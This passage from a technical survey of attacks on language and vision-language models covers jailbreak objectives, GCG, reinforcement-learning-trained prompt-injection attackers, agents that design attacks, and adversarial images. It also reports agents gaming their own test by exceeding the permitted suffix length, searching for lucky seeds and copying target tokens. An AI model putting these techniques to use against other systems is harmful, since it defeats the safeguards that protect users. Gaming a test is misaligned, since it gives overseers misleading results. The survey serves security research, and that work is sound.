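As before, C(x) is the set of prompts the attacker may submit. The reward R(y) is a score between 0 and 1 from a judge, which reads the answer y together with the original request. If R(y) is the true probability that y is harmful, the expected reward is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful answer. Nobody can calculate this sum over every answer in Y, but the attacker can estimate it by sampling answers from the model and averaging the judge's scores. Other rewards would suit other goals, such as eliciting false statements or facts that a developer has tried to make the model forget.

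The difficulty is to find out how changing the prompt would affect the average score. No gradient passes through the random draw of tokens. The policy-gradient method, known in this form as REINFORCE, avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities of the answers. Writing the expectation as a sum over all possible answers gives

∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) · ∇P(y | x′)
= Σ P(y | x′) · R(y) · ∇log P(y | x′)
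= E[ R(y) · ∇log P(y | x′) ]

The second line follows because the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P. The last line is again an average over the model's own answers, so the attacker can approximate it with a sample of answers. For each sampled answer, the attacker needs the judge's score and the gradient of the answer's log probability, which is the same kind of gradient the fixed-target loss uses. The attacker does not need gradients from the judge.

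Developers normally use this formula in reinforcement learning to adjust a model's weights, but here, as in the attacks on classifiers, only the input changes. Some other attacks train a second model to write the adversarial text. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), for example, takes the expectation over edits proposed by the attacker's model, whereas the method here takes it over answers sampled from the victim.

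### The leave-one-out baseline

With only a few samples, the estimate is noisy. If every answer has a positive score, every answer pulls the prompt towards itself, including the mediocre ones. Geisler and colleagues therefore compare each answer with the others, a technique that Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, introduced. For K sampled answers, the weight of answer i is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers:

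wᵢ = R(yᵢ) − [ sum over j ≠ i of R(yⱼ) ] / (K − 1)

The loss is then −Σ wᵢ · log P(yᵢ | x′). Suppose the judge scores four answers 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2.

| Score | Average of the other three | Weight | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Strong push towards this answer |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 | Moderate push away |
| 0.0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | Strongest push away |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 | Slight push away |

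At the next step, the search favours changes to the prompt that make the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. Doubling the probability of the first answer lowers the loss twice as much as halving the probability of the third. The answer that scored 0.2 gets a negative weight, even though the judge rated it slightly harmful, because its score was below the average of the others. Without the baseline, the search would have favoured changes that made this answer more likely, and the answer that scored zero would have had no effect.

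Subtracting the baseline does not bias the estimate if the answers are independent draws. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows, the baseline for one answer depends only on the others, and the gradient of log P averages to zero over all possible answers. The average is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so no change to the prompt can make every answer more likely.

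But if all four answers have the same score, all the weights are zero and the search has no direction. This may well happen early in an attack, when the model refuses every time. Geisler and colleagues therefore calculate the weights as if there were a fifth answer with a score of 0.1. If all four real answers score zero, each gets a weight of −0.025, and the search moves away from all of them. If all four score one, each gets a weight of 0.225.

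The attack also departs from purely random sampling. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, four random draws will contain no harmful answer 99.6% of the time. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four selected answers:

- a starting answer, usually the familiar opening of agreement, which the model may extend;
- one random answer;
- the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token;
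- a harmful answer from earlier in the attack, once one has appeared.

This makes the search more efficient but biases the estimate. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their practical loss is not strictly consistent, partly because the baseline changes with the answers. They claim consistency only for the ideal objective, given a well-calibrated judge and enough random samples.

The fixed-target loss is a special case of the same formula. If the attacker always uses the target opening as the sample, gives it a reward of 1 and uses no baseline, the loss becomes −log P(t₁ … t_H | x′). The fixed-target loss is therefore a heavily biased estimate of the expected reward, because it ignores the responses the model tends to generate and assumes that the target leads to success.

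### Results on HarmBench

Geisler and colleagues tested both losses on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judge models. They used two search methods, GCG and a version of PGD adapted to text. They made one attempt per request, generated an answer of up to 512 tokens with greedy decoding, and used HarmBench's judge, based on Llama 2 13B, to classify the answer as harmful or not. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

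| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected reward | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

With GCG, success on Llama 3 roughly doubled. Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 defended by circuit breakers, a form of training meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Over the full set of requests, the success rate rose from 2% to 23%. They report an increase from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests for which the fixed-target attack had succeeded on the undefended model. The attacks that reached 50% also started from harmful answers the undefended model had given.

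Better openings account for part of the gain. On undefended Llama 3, the fixed-target loss reached 70% with openings from AdvPrefix, while expected reward reached 73% with the standard opening and 81% with the AdvPrefix openings. Against circuit breakers, the AdvPrefix openings reached 14% with the fixed-target loss and 48% with expected reward. Scoring whole answers therefore helped more against the defended model.

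One attack on Llama 3 shows how the objective adapts. At step 7, a random answer was harmful, and the attack kept it as a target. By step 17, the greedy answer was harmful too, and the standard opening had become less likely again after growing more likely. Tests that removed parts of the method suggest the same mechanism. Adding only a random answer to the fixed target left the success rate almost unchanged, at 36%. Including harmful answers from earlier steps raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

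The extra information makes each step of GCG slower. A step took about 1.3 seconds with the fixed target and between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds with expected reward, depending on the length and harmfulness of the answers. In the timed comparison on Llama 3, expected reward still outperformed the fixed target for most running times.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) later found smaller gains in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, which tested both versions of GCG on 100 HarmBench requests with a different judge, StrongREJECT. Counting one answer per request, the expected-reward version succeeded on 37% of requests for Llama 3.1, compared with 32% for the other version. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the rates were 4% and 3%. The comparison with the earlier test is not exact because these attacks ran for 250 steps instead of 500. The judge may also matter,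 since Geisler and colleagues noted that the defended model often became repetitive late in its answers, and StrongREJECT may score such text lower.

Beyer and colleagues expected the fixed target to reduce refusals without making the remaining answers more harmful, because it rewards only agreement. The expected-reward attack showed almost the same pattern, even when they used StrongREJECT as the reward during the search. They could not explain this result, which casts doubt on how far the practical method optimises harmfulness itself.

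### When the reward model is wrong

An attack that maximises a judge's score may exploit the judge's errors, finding answers that score highly but aren't harmful. Treating the score as a probability also assumes that the judge is calibrated, so that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are harmful. Geisler and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1. These extreme scores also gave the search little guidance, so with GCG they scored shortened versions of each answer as well.

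Zhu and colleagues compared three common judges with human labels on 800 answers. Attacks on Gemma 2 actually succeeded about 10% of the time, but the judges' estimates were as high as nearly 40%. When asked about planting a bomb on an aircraft, one model gave sarcastic advice on growing seeds in the luggage, and all three judges, including HarmBench's, classified the reply as unsafe. StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three overall, but Beyer and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed with only 54% to 59% of its harmful labels.

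In Geisler and colleagues' GCG experiments, the same judge supplied the reward and decided whether the attack had succeeded, so an error in its scoring could both misdirect the attack and be counted as a success. They saw no systematic problem in a random selection of answers. However, one answer they print as successful, to a request about pirating files, begins by advising the reader to choose legal content and avoid copyrighted material.

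The PGD experiments provide a better check, because the reward came from a smaller judge based on Mistral 7B. For answers of 128 tokens, the expected-reward attack succeeded on Gemma 1.1 2B in 96% of cases according to the Mistral judge, but in 70% according to the Llama judge. Across the five models, the gap between the judges averaged about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for the fixed-target attack. This difference is consistent with the expected-reward attack partly exploiting errors specific to the Mistral judge. The attack kept most of its advantage over the fixed-target attack under the Llama judge, though on Llama 3 the advantage appeared only for the longer answers.

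*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a model to maximise the score from a reward model, a network that rates the quality of answers. Against the highest-ranked reward model on the RewardBench 2 test, two versions of the method produced gibberish that outscored GPT-5's reference answers in 97.6% and 100% of cases. A jailbreak has less freedom to exploit a judge this way, because the judge scores text written by the attacked model, which tends to write normal prose. But the expected-reward formula does not rule out a jailbreak that gets a high score by eliciting gibberish.

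Designers can remove some errors by changing how the reward combines qualities. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) scores relevance, harm and detail from 0 to 10, and multiplies relevance by the sum of the other two. A detailed answer on the wrong subject gets zero, whereas adding the three scores would give it 10 points. But a relevant and detailed answer with no harmful content can still get half the maximum.

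### Other ways to choose a target

More recent objectives still use a target answer but let it change during the search. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker samples several of the model's answers to the current prompt in each round. A scorer picks one that is harmful, relevant and specific, and the search then makes that answer more likely. This target is usually easier to reach than a standard opening because it comes from the model.

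Xiu and colleagues report that their method succeeded on all 100 test requests for each of 40 open models. The strongest earlier attack averaged 53.2% on four of those models. However, the scorer that selected the targets used nearly the same criteria as the one that judged success. This favours their method in the comparison, and the perfect result may partly reflect the similarity between the two scorers.

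Beyer and colleagues tried an objective that needs neither a target nor a judge during the search. It maximises the entropy of the first token of the answer:

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of starting with token t, and H is highest when the probability is spread evenly over many tokens. Refusals nearly always start in one of a few ways. Spreading out the probability makes the model start in many other ways, some of which lead to harmful answers. This suits an attacker who can ask repeatedly. If each answer has a 5% chance of being harmful, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent answers will be harmful.

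On Llama 3.1 with 50 answers per request, the entropy objective succeeded for 64% of requests after five search steps, and the fixed target succeeded for 46%. After 250 steps, they succeeded for 84% and 79%. With one answer per request, the fixed target did better, succeeding for 37% of requests compared with 29% for the entropy objective. The fixed target also did better against circuit breakers with 50 answers per request, succeeding for 11% compared with 7%.

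## Searching for adversarial text

Gradient methods work well on images because an attacker can change each pixel slightly. A red value of 120 can become 121, and the gradient predicts fairly accurately how such a small change affects the loss. In text, the attacker has to replace a whole token, and that change is usually too large for the gradient to predict its effect. One new word may reverse the meaning of a prompt or make no difference.

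Trying every possible string is also infeasible. Vicuna and Llama 2 have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible 20-token strings. Even changing a single token in one of these strings can produce about 640,000 different strings.

### Failed attacks and apparent robustness

In early 2023, automated text attacks mostly failed against chatbots with safety training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two of these attacks, ARCA and GBDA, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). Each attack could add 30 tokens to a conversation to try to make the model produce a toxic phrase. In the easier of two set-ups, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but in only 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded in 16% of cases on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

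The attacks could have failed because Vicuna was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems they knew had solutions. They collected pieces of text after which GPT-2 almost always produces the same token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They then tried up to a million token sequences in front of each piece and found some that led to a different, very rare token. An attack solved a problem if it found any sequence that produced the rare token. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Since both attacks failed on most of the problems even though solutions existed, their failure against a model cannot show that it is robust.

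Models that accept images provided further evidence. Carlini and colleagues used PGD on the pixels to make several vision-language models produce toxic text that the researchers had chosen, and they succeeded in every case. One of these models, MiniGPT-4, contained an unmodified copy of Vicuna. The right input vectors could therefore make Vicuna misbehave, and they conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect. They could not prove this, because an image can produce vectors that no text produces.

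### Greedy coordinate gradient

A month later, Zou and colleagues supported the conjecture with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and replaces tokens in the suffix to lower the fixed-target loss, using the gradient only to choose which replacements to test.

The method represents the token at position i as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the current token a and 0 for all the others. Let g(i, v) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token v. Replacing token a with token b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the new loss is roughly

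L(new) ≈ L(old) + g(i, b) − g(i, a).

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for all 640,000 replacements. The estimates are crude, because the formula treats a complete replacement as if it were a small change. Each step of GCG therefore checks some of them:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. This gives 5,120 possible replacements, from which GCG picks 512 at random.
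3. Run the model on each of the 512 candidate suffixes and calculate its actual loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 evaluations each, so finding one suffix took 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient computations. An attack on an image classifier may need only ten gradient computations.

Testing replacements at all positions made GCG much more effective than AutoPrompt, an older method that used the same kind of estimate but chose one position before each step and tested replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, GCG made Llama 2 produce an exact harmful string in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

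GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests by adding up their losses. A suffix built on 25 requests made Llama 2 comply with 84% of 100 new ones. Adding up losses across several open models produced suffixes that transferred to commercial chatbots. When Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Transfer improved in the first half of a run and then declined, probably because the suffix overfitted to the open models.

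GCG needs the weights of the target or of a similar model, and its suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. Transferred suffixes seem to work poorly on recent agents. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) reports that they often did worse than the harmful request alone, and suggests that the strange text made refusals more likely.

### Changing the vectors directly

A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the tokens and choose these vectors directly. Unlike tokens, vectors can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient methods work on them. The image attacks by Carlini and colleagues exploited the same weakness through the image vectors.

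The vectors produced by embedding attacks usually match no token, so an attacker cannot type them into another company's chatbot. These attacks are mainly useful for testing whether an open-weight model can still produce harmful content after safety training. A successful attack does not show that any text would elicit that content.

Converting the vectors back into text is difficult. Zou and colleagues tested PEZ, which repeatedly rounds vectors to the nearest token, and GBDA, which optimises the probabilities of different tokens at each position. Neither made Vicuna or Llama 2 produce any of the exact harmful strings.

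### Random search with token probabilities

Some commercial services report the probabilities of the tokens their models generate, which an attacker can use to measure progress without gradients. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a prompt template by hand, added a suffix and changed the suffix's tokens at random. They kept a change if it made the answer more likely to begin with a word of agreement. According to a GPT-4 judge, the method succeeded on every test request for several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o.

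Part of the attack's success came from the handwritten template, and some models needed their own version of it. The method also fails if the company withholds the model's output probabilities. Claude's were unavailable, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used other attacks on Claude models, including one in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

### Language models as attackers

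An attacker who can read only the replies can ask a language model to propose changes to a prompt, as in PAIR. TAP develops several versions of a prompt in parallel and drops the weakest. Evolutionary methods keep a collection of prompts, have a model vary or combine the best ones, and discard those that do worse. These methods produce readable text and need far fewer attempts than GCG, because the attacking model mostly proposes wordings that make sense. However, the search covers only the kinds of prompt that this model proposes.

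Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can carry out such attacks with little help. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four of them hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models, giving the attackers general instructions and one of 70 harmful goals for each conversation. The attackers mostly relied on flattery, claims of an educational purpose, hypothetical framing and gradual escalation. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the harmful requests directly to the targets, the most compliant model gave a fully harmful answer to only about 4% of them.

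The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals were achieved by at least one pairing of attacker and target. Success rates against individual targets ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet, counting a goal if any of the four attackers achieved it. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the goals against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B achieved only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it had obtained a harmful answer.

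### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

A developer can also train the attacking model to improve. For a task z, the attacking model writes a prompt p, and the reward r(z, p) is 1 if the target does what the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the attacking model's weights φ to

maximise over φ: E[ r(z, p) ], where p is drawn from π_φ(p | z).

Here π_φ(p | z) is the probability that the attacking model writes p given z. The method requires many queries and a way to recognise success, but no access to the target's weights or probabilities. In prompt injection, the attacker can often see whether the target took the planted action. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also rewards attacks that let the target still complete the user's task, which is harder to observe unless the attacker controls the test environment. The attacking model in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had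 no safety training, and it received each response and its score before trying again.

Training stalls if every attempt fails. Common algorithms draw K prompts for the same task and compare their rewards, and, as with the leave-one-out baseline, identical rewards give no direction. If each prompt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

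For K = 16, this is 56% if one prompt in 20 succeeds, but only 0.16% if one in 10,000 does.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Climbing the Hill* when they trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to carry out prompt injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. To solve it, they trained the attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. The table shows the percentage of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten prompts succeeded.

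| Targets during training, in order | Success on Luna | Success on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4 | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5 | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not tested | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

The attacking model first learned to beat an easy target, GPT-4o-mini, but almost none of what it learned worked on Luna. Yin and colleagues therefore checked before each stage that the attacking model already occasionally succeeded against the next target. A limitation of the method is that it needs suitable intermediate models, and an attacker might not have access to any.

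The final attacking model also worked on models it was not trained against. With ten prompts per case, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6 Luna, 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised its success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. It then succeeded in 73.9% of cases on Muse Spark 1.3, although Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to prompt injection. An attacker may therefore not have to start again when a company updates its model.

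A trained attacker may still find only one kind of weakness, because repeating a successful trick earns the full reward. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but not both. Their method first generates a varied set of goals and then trains the attacker to pursue them.

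### Human attackers

Human attackers need only the access that ordinary users have, and they can change their approach completely after a refusal. When GCG suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them to work. Attackers have more options in a conversation than in a single prompt. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people who attacked defended models over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-turn attacks against the same defences had success rates below 10%.

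Skilled people are expensive, however, and their attacks are hard to repeat under identical conditions. Humans may also no longer be the strongest attackers. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against models that were learning to resist it. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI has not released the model or the details of its training, so outsiders cannot easily judge how fair the comparison was.

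### Agents that design attacks

People designed the search procedures in all the methods above, but AI agents can now design them too. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, 33 published white-box attacks, their results and a program for testing new ones. The agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget, examined the result and repeated this about 100 times.

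One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best algorithm got the model to label 80% as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack. The published attacks reached a lower loss on the development request but a higher loss on the new ones.

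In another test, the agent developed algorithms for making three small models produce random tokens. The best of these algorithms then succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best published attack succeeded in 82% after automated tuning. The goal was only to make the model print one specific word, which is much simpler than directing an agent through a series of harmful actions.

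Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. On one development task, Claude reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with the full collection of attacks, compared with 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Its best algorithm for random tokens built on ADC, which starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually forces it towards a single token. This approach succeeded where PEZ and GBDA had failed.

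The agents also exploited flaws in the test. When Claude ran out of real improvements in one run, it exceeded the permitted suffix length and searched for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss on the development request without making the attack more effective on new ones. GPT-5.5 copied the target tokens into the starting input, which produced a very low loss but no useful attack. Researchers who automate the search therefore need test cases that the agent cannot see.

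Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, applied a similar idea to black-box attacks. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had an agent, Kimi K3, revise them, combine them and invent new ones. To choose which programs to combine, the system considered how well their descendants had performed. If R(c) is the average success rate of descendant c, it draws a score for each program from the distribution

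Beta( 1 + Σ R(c), 1 + Σ (1 − R(c)) ).

A program whose three descendants had success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets an average score of 3.4 / 5 = 0.68. One with no descendants averages 0.5, but its scores vary widely, so the system sometimes tries it too. This lets a program with little success of its own contribute a useful component.

Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success rate on four development models from 18.8% to 47.3%. For a method that encoded requests in emoji, the rate rose from 0.5% to 60.5%. A published jailbreak's failure is therefore weak evidence that the underlying idea no longer works.

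Ma and colleagues then let agents choose and adapt the programs for 50 new harmful requests, with at most ten queries to the target for each. The agents succeeded on 100% of requests for GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Sol result may be partly due to the use of the related GPT-5.6 Luna during development. In a test on Gemini with 20 requests, Kimi K3 succeeded on 25% without the programs, 50% with the original ones and 75% with the full set. Adapting the programs also mattered, because fixed programs transferred unevenly. One averaged 96.5% success on the development models but succeeded on only 12% of requests for Gemini.

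Other agents look for reusable explanations of why attacks work. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 investigate two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running on three Chinese models. Before each attack, the investigating agent had to state why it should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. It kept an explanation only after at least three confirmations. With one attempt per new case, attacks based on these explanations succeeded in 47.0% of cases, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. The advantage was smaller over the attack texts supplied with the three benchmarks, which averaged about 37% and did slightly better than the new method on one benchmark.

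In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), the commercial agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly wrote its own versions of a jailbreak method and never refused, despite its safety training. These versions had average success rates of 75% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 72% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 74% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An attacker can succeed on most requests without having one prompt technique that works on all of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Ma and colleagues succeeded with every request on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they used different requests, and their agents could pick a new technique for each one. Against the best-defended models, an attacker may therefore have to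 search again for each request, but with an agent that search can take fewer than ten queries.

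## Adversarial images against vision-language models

Attackers who can use images avoid most of the difficulty of searching for adversarial text, because gradient methods work directly on pixels. Carlini and colleagues made several models produce toxic text this way. They allowed any change to the picture, which suits a user trying to jailbreak a model. An attacker targeting honest users has a harder task. If someone asks a model about a picture from a website, the picture has to look normal to that person but make the model give the attacker's answer.

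### Forcing a caption with full access

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tested such attacks on OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters that combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model. Let q be the picture, z the text prompt and y a caption that a person wrote for the picture, with tokens y₁ to yₘ. The untargeted attack makes this caption as improbable as possible:

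maximise over δ: −Σ log p(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁, z, q + δ), where no number in δ exceeds ε

To make the model output a particular sentence ŷ, the attacker minimises the same expression with ŷ in place of y. This is the fixed-target loss used against text models, but the attacker changes pixels instead of tokens. Schlarmann and Hein optimised both losses with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

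The untargeted attack made the captions wrong, although in principle it could have led the model to a different correct caption, since the human caption y is only one of many acceptable ones. For example, the model captioned a row of elephants as a kitten. Schlarmann and Hein measured the damage with CIDEr, which scores a caption by the words and phrases it shares with human-written ones. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, a budget of 1/255 (one step for each colour value) lowered the average score from 84.01 to 9.59. At 4/255 the score fell to 1.69, below the score of about 3 for human captions shuffled at random among the pictures.

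The targeted attack counted as successful only if the model's output contained the exact sentence. The table shows the success rates after 500 steps.

| Target sentence | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.66% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.00% | 83.80% |

Making the model output a chosen sentence took far more computation than degrading its captions. In a smaller test on 100 pictures at 1/255, ten steps of the untargeted attack lowered the CIDEr score to 38.57, but ten steps of the targeted attack never succeeded. Targeted success was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Success with the password sentence at 1/255 rose to 86% when the prompt included four example pictures that the attacker could also alter.

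### How much text an input can control

The longer sentence was harder to force, and control over more pictures helped. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this relationship between input and output directly. The experiments had no images. Fort changed the vectors that a language model computes for its first *a* input tokens, and tried to make the model continue with a random sequence of t tokens. The longest sequence that succeeded about half the time was proportional to the number of vectors under attack:

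t_max = κ · a

The constant κ ranged from about 24 to 128 in the Pythia family of open models. So in the most vulnerable model, changing the vector for a single input token could determine the exact content of about 128 output tokens.

Fort explained these numbers by counting bits. A vector consists of d numbers of 16 bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit is then

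χ = 16d / (κ · log₂V).

For the smallest Pythia model, d is 512, V is 50,304 and κ is 24.2. One vector has 8,192 bits and 24.2 tokens have about 378, so their ratio, χ, is about 22. Across the Pythia models, χ stayed between 15 and 25, although the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Microsoft's Phi-1 was an outlier at 49. Fort took the near-constant ratio as support for the hypothesis that adversarial examples exist because attackers control many more dimensions of the input than they need to determine the output.

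The same hypothesis helps explain why text attacks are weaker. On the smallest model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to control one output token, so a bit of text was at least as effective as a bit of a vector. But a token has only about 16 bits, compared with 8,192 for a vector.

Images also reach the language model as vectors, and even small pixel changes can encode many bits. At a limit of 1/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 image can take three values, which gives about 240,000 bits. At Fort's ratio of 20 input bits per output bit, the image could control roughly 760 tokens. Yet attacks at this limit usually failed to produce the sentence about vaccination, which has only about ten tokens. Fort's ratio probably does not apply to pixels, because Fort set no limit on how far the vectors could move, whereas tiny pixel changes can produce only some of the possible vectors.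 The search was also incomplete, since success kept rising with more steps.

Audio reaches a language model in much the same way as images. An encoder converts a recording from a long list of numbers to vectors, so an attacker with the weights can use the same losses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, cited in *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026), hid instructions in images and audio with perturbations that worked on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Schlarmann and Hein object that those perturbations had no size limit, so users would notice them. A limit like ε is also a poor measure of what people can hear, because loud music masks noise that would be obvious in a quiet passage.

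### Matching the features of another picture

Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so an outside attacker has to build the image on surrogates. The most successful methods do not involve a language model at all. The attacker chooses a target picture, such as a photograph of a freight train, and alters the original picture until a surrogate vision encoder produces similar vectors for the two:

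maximise over δ: cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), where no number in δ exceeds ε

Here f is the surrogate encoder, and cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the attack transfers, the commercial model describes a freight train in its own words. The target is open-ended because any description of a train will do, so the attacker doesn't have to choose an output string. Kos and colleagues had earlier matched latent vectors in the same way to make a decoder produce a different image.

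AttackVLM introduced this approach for vision-language models in 2023, using CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, as surrogates. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AttackVLM showed that matching a picture to another picture works better than matching it to a caption. A later method, AnyAttack, trained a network on a large collection of unlabelled images to generate the perturbation, so the attacker doesn't have to run a new search for each picture.

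These methods rarely fooled the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues found that in the failed attacks, the perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image, with no recognisable detail. The models often detected something odd in the image. When AttackVLM failed, 6% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 45% of Gemini 2.0's contained vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

Their method, M-Attack, forces the perturbation to contain more detail. At each step, it takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts the perturbation to make the crop resemble the target image or a crop of the target. Each large region therefore has to resemble the target by itself. M-Attack also averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders that divide the image into patches of different sizes, so that the perturbation relies less on the quirks of any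 one encoder. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

Matching the whole image to the whole target produced the highest similarity on the surrogate models but the lowest success on the commercial models. The similarity score is therefore another inconsistent objective, because a higher score can mean a weaker attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes part of the problem to using only the encoder's final output, which makes the perturbation overfit to the surrogate.

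### Why averaging over crops steadies the gradient

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of M-Attack's random crops. The gradients from two successive crops were almost at right angles, although the crops share many of their pixels and would be expected to produce similar gradients for them. As a result, each step added little movement in the direction of the previous one.

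Most current vision encoders produce inconsistent gradients for heavily overlapping crops because they divide their input along a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Their gradients are also concentrated in sharp spikes, which no longer line up after a small shift. ResNet-50, an older network that does not use patches, had much more consistent gradients across such crops.

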